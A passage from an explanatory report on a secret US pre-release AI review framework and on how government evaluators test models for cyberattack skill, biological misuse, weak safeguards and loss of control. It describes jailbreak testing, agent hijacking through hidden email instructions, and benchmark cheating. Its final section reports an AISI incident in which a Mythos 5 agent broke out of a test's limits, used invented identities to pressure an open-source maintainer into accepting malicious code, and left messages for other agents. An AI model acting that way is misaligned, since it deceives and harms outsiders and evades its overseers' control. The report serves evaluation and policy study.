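The same sources said that the framework excludes open-weight models and states that it does not restrict them after release. The order does not distinguish between open and closed models, so the exclusion seems to have come from the officials who wrote the framework. However, Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told companies at the 4 August meeting that they were considering including open models.

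The exclusion is hard to defend on security grounds, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. Nolan points out that it also applies to the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

A voluntary American framework could do little about Chinese models in any case. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it "was never going to be the right tool" for them. Chinese companies are unlikely to hand unreleased models to the NSA, and if only American developers of open models submitted theirs, the reviews might slow them down while their Chinese rivals carried on. But this does not explain why an American company about to publish its weights should be unable to ask for a review. Such a company could presumably still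 approach CAISI, whose agreements are separate from the framework.

Developers of open models disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. It spares them a possible delay while they try to catch up with the leaders. But some told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval, and others did not know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. Few could read the framework to find out. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Nvidia, a large American developer of open-weight models, did have staff at the meetings.

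### Reasons for secrecy, and objections

The order classifies only the benchmarking process. It neither classifies the framework nor requires anyone to publish it, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) points out. In August, an unnamed White House official indicated that the framework was unclassified but added that this did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), a court filing, quotes the remark from an Axios report.

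Mitchell's sources had heard the secrecy justified on national security grounds and because the framework would change as the technology developed. National security is a strong argument for hiding the benchmark. If the tasks were public, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign intelligence services would learn which abilities worried the NSA. It is a much weaker argument for hiding who conducts a review or how they choose trusted partners. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

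The other justification is weak, since agencies regularly publish rules and revise them later. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes a compromise: keep the benchmarks secret, but publish a simpler screen based on computing power or capability and update it as models improve. Developers could then tell whether to expect a review. The screen would flag some harmless models and miss some harmful ones, but it would only be used to determine which developers should contact the government.

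Supporters of stricter AI rules and critics of overregulation have both objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favours enforceable federal rules, complained that the framework, a rulebook for protecting the public, could not work if only technology companies knew what was in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about overregulation, predicted something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. Neither can tell whether the rules are too weak or too strict without seeing the text. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who is co-sponsoring a bill on frontier AI, also objected to the choice of agency. She wants a civilian body to do the work, "where it can be seen and questioned".

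Britain's AISI has tested American models before their release, and the framework may affect when it can do so. When Axios asked in August whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner, the White House and the European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not reply. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed as unanswered whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

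### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

The only official description of the documents has come from a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records and allows agencies to withhold them only under listed exemptions. On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies. The requests went to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce bureau that handles export controls. The cyber office replied that limited resources would delay its answer beyond the usual 20 days. None of the four had produced a record by 1 September, when Protect Democracy sued in federal court in Washington.

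Protect Democracy argued that the order classified only the benchmarking and that officials had already shown the framework to private companies. It wanted the records by 30 September, arguing that California's legislature, investors and independent evaluators were making decisions that depended on rules they could not read. Some of its public statements go beyond the evidence. Writing for the organisation in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) says that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. Officials did something close to that in June, but no known part of the framework lets them block a release.

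In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the government refused to release anything in response, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. It did provide a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record without revealing it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the index, which covers 30 records and 60 pages.

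One entry is a seven-page document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. A framework that short has little room for detailed procedures, which may be why some of the companies found little guidance in it. Another entry is a seven-page draft of the executive order, dated 24 May, that discusses the cyber office's authorities. The government cites this draft as its record of the legal authority for both the framework and the clearinghouse, which suggests that it found no separate legal opinion in its search. The other 28 records are messages to AI developers about trusted partners.

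The government gave three grounds for withholding the framework. It invoked the exemption for national security, claiming that disclosure could cause "grave damage". It also relied on a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and on the exemption for internal deliberations, legal advice and communications with the president.

The national security claim is hard to reconcile with what the White House official said in August, because that exemption protects only properly classified information. Officials may have classified the framework later, or the official may have overlooked some classified passages. The claim about deliberations has a similar weakness, since that exemption normally protects documents written before a decision, and an official had called this one final. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, had told Mitchell in August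 that such final decisions were "textbook public records". The protection for presidential communications may serve the government better. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims by 6 November.

### Use of the framework since August

The 28 messages are the best public evidence that officials have used the procedure. Almost all are emails, one is a letter from the Commerce Department, and all identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. The government withheld the messages partly as confidential business information. It said the partners' names came from customer lists that developers had submitted to the cyber office. So it seems that a developer proposes some of its customers and the government replies with the names it has cleared.

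The earliest message is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework's date and one day before news broke that OpenAI was limiting its new models to trusted partners at the government's request. Officials were therefore already clearing partners in June, so the framework probably put an existing practice into writing. They also called at least one model "covered", either then or when they later compiled the index, although the benchmark for deciding which models are covered was not due until August.

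The latest message in the index dates from 17 September, so the procedure was still in use almost seven weeks after the agencies finished the framework. The index supports Protect Democracy's statement to the court on 1 September that new models were "moving through the secret pre-release review now". The messages may have continued after 17 September, since later emails could have fallen outside the scope of the search, which the parties had settled on 15 September. The government's letter does not identify the companies or the models.

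Developers have disclosed a little about individual models. On 21 July, shortly before the agencies finished the framework, Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. In October, Anthropic reorganised its programme for defenders into three levels of access, for which security teams can apply, and moved the Project Glasswing members into one of them. The programme covers Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and future models. In its short notice of the change, Anthropic describes admission as a matter between the company and the applicants, and does not mention whether the government has to clear them.

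## How do evaluators measure a model's ability to attack critical software?

The NSA's benchmark for covered frontier models is secret, but CAISI and Britain's AISI have published results from their own cyber tests, along with much of the method. The tests are of three kinds: puzzles that isolate a single skill, exploit-development tasks that use real flaws in widely used software, and cyber ranges that require a complete attack on a simulated company network. A good range takes months to build, so evaluators have only a handful of them, compared with hundreds of puzzles. Rankings based on puzzles are therefore statistically more reliable, but range results are better evidence of what a model could do to a real organisation.

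### Security puzzles

The puzzles come from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text called the flag. A computer can mark each answer by checking whether the model produced the right text. CAISI's CTF-Archive contains 285 difficult puzzles from a platform developed by Arizona State University, and a model's score is the percentage it solves.

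AISI grades its 96 puzzles by the experience a person would need to solve them, and uses 70 of them to compare new models with old ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* rates 18 of the 70 as suitable for someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, such as a data analyst, and eight as requiring ten or more years in the field. No model completed an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed such puzzles 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

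Progress like this makes tests outdated. In December 2025 CAISI was still measuring cyber skill with two older benchmarks, Cybench and CVE-Bench, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about 74 and 66 per cent respectively. By July 2026 CAISI listed both benchmarks as historical.

Harder puzzles would still differ from real attacks. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) criticises puzzles for being unrealistic, limited in complexity and poor at representing how defenders monitor their systems. A model can safely assume that a puzzle has a solution, because someone put the flaw there for players to find, and the model has no alarms to avoid.

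### Exploits for a browser engine

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 real flaws in V8, the component that runs web pages' code in Chrome, Edge and other browsers. It leaves on all the protections that ordinary users have. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each flaw against the version of V8 then in use, which gives some idea of the difficulty. Google had already fixed the flaws, and the model receives both the vulnerable version and the fix. The test therefore measures how well a model can exploit a known flaw to attack people who have not yet updated their browsers, not whether it could have found the flaw.

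Earlier benchmarks mostly gave a pass or a fail, and several counted a crash as a pass. Lee and Brumley objected that crashing a browser takes very different abilities from taking it over. They award up to 16 flags for each flaw, in five groups that correspond to the stages of an expert's work. A model earns the easiest flags by making the browser's engine run the faulty code, and the next by making the fault cause a visible failure. The last three groups, in order of difficulty, require the model to gain limited control inside the engine's protected area, gain control outside it, and run any code the attacker chooses.

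A program awards the flags by comparing what happens on the vulnerable and repaired versions. For the harder flags, it also sets a new random challenge each time. A model therefore can't pass by announcing success or repeating an old answer. This precaution matters because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its own cyber evaluations. Lee and Brumley also limit each attempt to 300 turns, each made up of one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. A spending limit would have penalised expensive models, and a time limit would have penalised those on slow servers.

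In May 2026, the eight publicly available models that Lee and Brumley tested could routinely reach the faulty code and cause crashes. Only one of them, GPT-5.5, took control, and on only one flaw. Mythos Preview, which was not available to the public, gained full control on 18 of the 41 flaws. Testing only released models that month would have badly underestimated the capabilities that already existed, which is a practical argument for testing before release.

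CAISI runs its own version of ExploitBench and reports the percentage of available flags that a model earns. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026) compares GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with three closed American models. CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards off. The figure after each score is its standard error.

| Model | ExploitBench, % of flags | CTF-Archive, % of puzzles |
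|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 2.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 48.4 ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |

The two tests rank the models differently. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on the puzzles, though the difference could be due to chance, and far lower on exploits. Opus 4.8 nearly matched GPT-5.5 on exploits but solved far fewer puzzles. An official who saw only the puzzle scores would have had no reason to treat Mythos Preview as exceptional.

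Two weeks later the American and British testers examined another Chinese model, Kimi K3, shortly before its developer, Moonshot AI, was due to publish the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives it 32 per cent on ExploitBench. According to The Decoder, neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 completed an exploit, whereas the leading American models averaged 20 out of 41. A pass-or-fail test would have scored both Chinese models at zero and hidden the difference between them. The joint assessment also gives GLM-5.2 24 per cent, nearly three standard errors above CAISI's earlier figure, so the stated errors probably do not capture all the variation between rounds of testing.

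Both assessments cover Chinese models and appeared after the administration had, according to Transformer, stopped CAISI from publishing. The halt may have applied only to American models, or it may have begun after June.

### Attacks on a simulated network

A real attack involves many steps, and a model that can do each one separately may still fail to complete the whole attack. Evaluators test for this with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. AISI's "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete them. AISI gives each model ten attempts and lets it use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

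In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. GPT-5.5 also finished within weeks, which suggested to AISI that the advance was not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By July, four publicly released closed models had finished, the best of them in seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3 finished once and reached step 17 on average.

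AISI concluded from the April result that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems on its own, once someone had given it access to the network. AISI drew no stronger conclusion because the range had no defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The range's designers had also built in a route to the end.

A failure on a range can be hard to interpret. Mythos Preview at first failed AISI's industrial range, "Cooling Tower", but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never reached the part that tests skill with industrial equipment. A later version of the model completed the range in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. AISI also cautions that when a model stalls, its progress chart does not show whether it lacked the security skill for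 the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan.

### Zero Energy

AISI warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the strongest models. It responded by building Zero Energy, a range that simulates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The American security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the security design. The machines have automated protection, and the network has strict controls on administrators' accounts. AISI did not plant an attack route through the network. A model starts without an account on the network and has to gain administrative control of the research section.

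The Jakarta Post reported that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, after an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

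GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours, the figure some headlines used, and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

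AISI's technical report qualifies its findings in many ways. OpenAI's safeguards were off during the test. No person or AI system was monitoring the network and responding to attacks, and AISI had disabled one of Windows' own protections because it worked badly in the simulation. The software lacked updates released from September 2026 onwards. Most real companies also rely on cloud services, which the simulation did not include.

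AISI had also misconfigured the network, which let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. They still had no login details, but they effectively started as an intruder already inside the network. The next version will test models starting both outside and inside the network.

The mistake made the test easier than AISI intended, so the findings may not be "a floor, not a ceiling", as AISI describes them. Better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could all have improved the results, but nobody yet knows how the models would do on the range as designed. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more reliable, because the older model presumably had the same advantage and still failed.

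Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

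The evaluation company Irregular uses a suite called FrontierCyber to test models on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra had a higher success rate than GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks labelled Easy (63 per cent, up from 14), Medium (30, up from 15) and Hard (39, up from 17). Neither model solved any of the Elite tasks. Both models did better on the Hard tasks than on the Medium ones, which suggests that the labels do not reliably predict how difficult a model will find a task.

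### One number for ability

CAISI avoids relying on such labels by estimating the difficulty of tasks from the results themselves. It borrows the method, item response theory, from the designers of examinations for people. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its probability of solving the task is one half. The probability approaches 1 as ability rises above difficulty and 0 as ability falls below it. CAISI estimates abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best fit a large table of models' results on tasks.

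The method is most useful when evaluators have tested different models on different benchmarks. Suppose they tested older models only on Cybench, newer ones only on CTF-Archive, and a few models on both. The scores of those few show how much harder CTF-Archive is, and CAISI can then place all the models on the same scale. CAISI (2026) combined 16 benchmarks and 35 models this way for its evaluation of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May.

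Under this formula, a model's odds on a task (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure) are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty δ cancels, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities θ. CAISI scales ability scores so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in odds.

GPT-5.5 scored 1260 in the May evaluation and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. These are overall scores for five domains, only one of which is cyber. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

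The same 460-point gap produces a larger or smaller difference in success rates depending on how hard the task is. On tasks where DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeds 10 per cent of the time, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a success rate of about 61 per cent. On tasks where DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeds 90 per cent of the time, it gives GPT-5.5 about 99 per cent. Two models can therefore seem almost equal on an easy benchmark and be far apart on a hard one.

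CAISI gives each of the two scores a 95 per cent confidence interval of plus or minus 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the true ratio of the odds probably lies between 11 and 18. That range is fairly narrow, but it is valid only if the formula is right.

CAISI says it chose the formula, the simplest of its family, for its simplicity and predictive accuracy. The formula estimates only one ability for each model. Two models that attempt the same tasks and solve the same number get the same estimate, even if one solved the hardest tasks and failed some easy ones. CAISI also fits a separate scale for cyber skill alone, but a single number still cannot show that, in the July scores, Opus 4.8 was almost level with GPT-5.5 at exploits and well behind it at puzzles.

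Limited data can also make these measurements less precise. Because of how Moonshot AI was hosting Kimi K3, the testers could run only some of their usual tests and had to estimate the model's place on the cyber scale from ExploitBench alone. They warned that this estimate had a wider margin of error than those for the other models.

### The eight-month lag

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is best known for finding that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI measures lag by plotting models' abilities against their release dates and fitting a straight line to each country's frontier models, meaning those that beat every earlier model from that country. The lag is the time between the lines. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in April 2026 and performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

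If GPT-5 scored roughly 800 points, American models gained about 460 points in those eight months. At that rate, the odds of solving a given task rise tenfold about every seven months. But Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored 999, so more than half of the gain came in the two months before GPT-5.5. An eight-month lag can therefore mean a much larger gap in ability at some times than at others.

Other estimates of the lag are shorter. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), DeepSeek admits in its technical paper to a lag of three to six months, and outside estimates put the American lead at about seven months. CAISI's account makes the disagreement look wider because CAISI interprets DeepSeek's benchmark figures as a claim to match models only two months old. For cyber skill alone, AISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro five months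 behind on narrow tasks. On The Last Ones, the model did worse than an American model that was released seven months earlier and had not been at the frontier.

CAISI's result depends heavily on the choice of tests. In the DeepSeek evaluation, GPT-5.5 led by seven percentage points or less on six of the nine benchmarks and by more than 30 on the other three. Two of those three were PortBench, CAISI's own private programming test, and a set of abstract reasoning problems that only a few outsiders may have seen. The third was CTF-Archive, of which GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 32 per cent.

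When a test is private, outsiders cannot check whether the tasks are fair or the marking is correct, and a developer cannot find out whether a fault in the set-up lowered its model's score. Outsiders also have reason to doubt CAISI's impartiality, since part of its job is to defend American companies abroad.

Private tests are useful because models can learn public ones. If the questions and answers are in a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory more than skill. Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in capability, and CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. But it scored 42 per cent on PortBench, well below the 60 per cent CAISI had recorded for the older Opus 4.6.

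In response to suspicions of bias, CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a public science test to rule out errors in its own set-up. The advance commitment answers the charge of cherry-picking if CAISI's account is true, but it does not show that the set of benchmarks was fair.

Most of the other six benchmarks were too easy to separate the models, so the small gaps on them are weak evidence that the models were equal. CTF-Archive is better evidence for CAISI's conclusion, because it is public and showed the largest gap. But CAISI ran only some of the puzzles on DeepSeek V4 Pro and used the item response model to estimate its results on the rest, so the 32 per cent figure is partly a prediction.

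The findings on GLM-5.2 were much less open to dispute. CAISI judged its cyber skill similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and AISI reached the same conclusion using its own puzzles. CAISI compared its overall ability to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap in cyber skill seems to have narrowed. But AISI warned that this did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

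### From a score to a threshold

The NSA's threshold for covered frontier models is classified, but the published tests show what the choices are and where each could go wrong.

The simplest rule would be a cut-off on a scale like CAISI's, perhaps the score at which a model has an even chance of solving a chosen set of difficult tasks. With a margin of error of 28 points, though, a model that scores 20 points above the cut-off might really belong below it. Officials would have to decide, on grounds other than statistics, whether to cover every model that might be above the cut-off given the margin of error, which would delay some harmless models, or only those clearly above it, which would miss some dangerous ones.

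An average score can also hide the skill that matters most. If puzzles counted for much of the total, a model that was mediocre at puzzles but exceptional at producing exploits could stay below the threshold. Officials could avoid this by using a milestone instead, such as covering any model that produces complete exploits for a certain number of flaws or finishes a certain cyber range. Such a rule is easy to explain and is tied to something an attacker would want to do.

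Luck affects milestone results more. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is one in ten, it would have about a 35 per cent chance of failing every attempt in a second set of ten, and the same model would then fall below the threshold. The rule would also have to specify the computing budget, because Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens.

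Officials could instead define the threshold by comparison, and cover any model at least as capable as Mythos Preview was in April. This would suit the order's purpose, since the order was largely a response to that model. The comparison could also move to new tests as old ones became too easy. But a fixed standard would soon cover many more models. If the test had been finishing The Last Ones, Kimi K3 would have passed it in July, just over three months after Mythos Preview. Haigh expects open-weight models with skills comparable to those of the Astra models to appear during 2027.

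Whatever form the threshold takes, the test has to include tasks that the best models fail. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench. When a model solves every task, the item response formula sets no upper limit on its ability, because a higher value of θ always fits the results better. ExploitBench can still show that such a model exceeds a lower threshold, but not by how much, or whether the next model is more dangerous.

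Developers can still release a model that crosses a threshold. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the level of cyber skill that the company labels "Critical", and OpenAI released it with safeguards. Under the June order, a covered model only becomes eligible for the voluntary review. Developers cannot look up the NSA's threshold, but they can run ExploitBench and compare their results with CAISI's published score for Mythos Preview. A developer whose model scores as high can reasonably expect the NSA to want to see it.

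## How do they test for biological misuse, weak safeguards and loss of control?

Evaluators can let a model attack a simulated network, but letting one coach a novice through making a real pathogen would be too dangerous. They instead measure what the model knows about biology, how its answers compare with those of experts, and whether it helps beginners with harmless laboratory work that takes similar skills.

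### From question sets to the laboratory

Question sets are the cheapest of these tests. Specialists write problems about laboratory methods, such as why an experiment failed, and evaluators mark the model's answers. Human experts can take the same test, so that the model's score can be compared with theirs. The best models were already beating experts on published tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting by the time of the largest public trial of whether such knowledge helps beginners in practice, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

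There are good reasons to doubt that a model that answers biology test questions correctly would help a novice cause harm. The person who writes a test question knows which details matter, but a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Laboratory work also takes manual skills that people usually learn by watching someone else.

The trial ran for eight weeks in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone first had four hours of general training in using AI. In the laboratory, staff taught them only safety. The five tasks included growing cells, assembling DNA and producing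 a harmless virus. The models ran without safety classifiers. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either. The largest was in growing cells, where 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group.

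AI may still have helped, because there were only nine successes on the core tasks, and one more in the AI group would have made the groups level. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of their success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI either greatly lowering or greatly raising the success rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

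The results on partial progress are somewhat clearer. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis planned after the results were known, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That would be a modest benefit, and the range suggests a huge one is unlikely.

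The participants' experience helps explain why the benefit was small. The models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, the AI group grew less confident that the models were helping, while the internet group grew more confident that AI would have helped them.

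A later model could correct many of those errors, so a null result from 2025 does not show that a model released in 2026 is safe. GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the trial, became available to participants only about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, because both the models and people's skill in using them will improve. The trial also left out obtaining materials and equipping a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. Its lesson about testing methods should remain useful for longer than its results: a model can beat experts in a written test and still be of limited use to a beginner in a laboratory.

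Repeating the trial for every new model is impractical because eight weeks in the laboratory would not fit into the 30 days of government access that the June order allows, even if the participants were ready to start. Reviewers therefore have to combine question sets, older trials and expert judgement. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reviewed Claude Opus 4.6 and judged the risk of catastrophe "very low but not negligible" for known types of chemical and biological weapon. For new types it judged the risk low, "but with substantial uncertainty".

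### Refusals and the detail in an answer

CAISI also tested safeguards in its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. One test used 30 requests for help with cyberattacks. Each request stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many cyber tasks would otherwise be legitimate. Other AI models graded the answers, and CAISI reported how often GLM-5.2 fully complied.

CAISI then repeated the requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. It tried 30 public jailbreaks and used the most effective one for each model. A jailbroken model may agree to help but give a useless answer, so CAISI also measured detail by checking each answer for keywords that a useful one would contain. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests even with a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed.

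GLM-5.2 refused nothing when CAISI gave it ten exploit-writing tasks from ExploitBench that had no openly malicious framing. CAISI counted how many of the 300 permitted turns a model completed before it refused or a filter stopped it. The first test alone would have made GLM-5.2's protection look fairly good. Its safeguards seem to respond mainly to stated intentions, which is a serious weakness because few attackers will state theirs.

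On sensitive biological questions, GLM-5.2 complied more often than the American models and gave more detail, but it complied less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison. CAISI, which keeps these questions private, scored compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a wrong answer counts against a model as much as a correct one.

CAISI also tested the models with different protections. It tested the American models as the public gets them, with the developers' filters on, while it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added filters, as someone who downloaded the model might. It cautions that Z.ai's own service might give different results. This is a reasonable way to compare an attacker's options, but it cannot show how much of the difference comes from training and how much from filters. The GLM-5.2 figures are also a lower bound on misuse, because an attacker with the weights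 can remove the refusals altogether.

Developers of closed models can give government testers much more access. OpenAI gave the British government prototypes of its safeguards, models without any protections and access to its internal monitoring models, according to CyberScoop. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, worked covertly and still got past the safeguards of all four popular chatbots they tested, MeriTalk reported in November 2026.

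### Instructions hidden in an email

Refusal tests cover attacks by the user. When the model is an agent, meaning that it can use tools and act on its own over many steps, an outsider may also attack the user through it. The outsider can hide instructions in an email or a document, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. Evaluators call this agent hijacking.

CAISI's private test, HijackEval, puts the model in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. The model works on an ordinary task but encounters an attacker's hidden instructions to do a malicious one, and CAISI records whether it follows them. The test used four malicious tasks and three places to hide the instructions. For each combination, CAISI used one set of examples to find the best of 31 public attacks, much as a real attacker would practise first, then measured that attack's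 success on another set.

None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, so CAISI also used an automated system that invents attacks, tries them on a particular model and refines the promising ones. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. A perfect score against known attacks can overstate a model's security, especially if its developer has trained it to resist those attacks. But the automated test used only one malicious task, hidden in one place, and CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

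Hijacking can also make ordinary software flaws more dangerous. In 2025, CAISI's testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and at first thought attackers could not exploit them. When the testers combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, it worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). Testing the model alone would not have revealed this attack, which could have let an attacker control the agent's computer for that session and impersonate the user on websites.

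### Models that leave the exercise

To test for loss of control, evaluators give the model a legitimate task instead of asking it to do harm. They then look for unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions its operators did not authorise. The most revealing tasks are hard or impossible to complete within the rules. In the summer of 2026, however, the most important findings came by accident, during tests of cyber skill.

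AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs, when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also left messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

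Mythos 5 misbehaved in about one in five of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. Those rates are poor guides to how either model would behave elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents built on its work, so the runs were not independent. AISI had also misconfigured the task in some runs, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that there was no solution within the rules. The misconfiguration does not explain all of the misbehaviour, because in some runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still broke out of the task's limits.

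AISI had deliberately connected the models to the internet and switched off the developers' cyber filters. It had not prohibited deception, and nobody had told the models to deceive anyone. AISI found no resulting harm and could not determine when the agent understood that it was acting on the real world.

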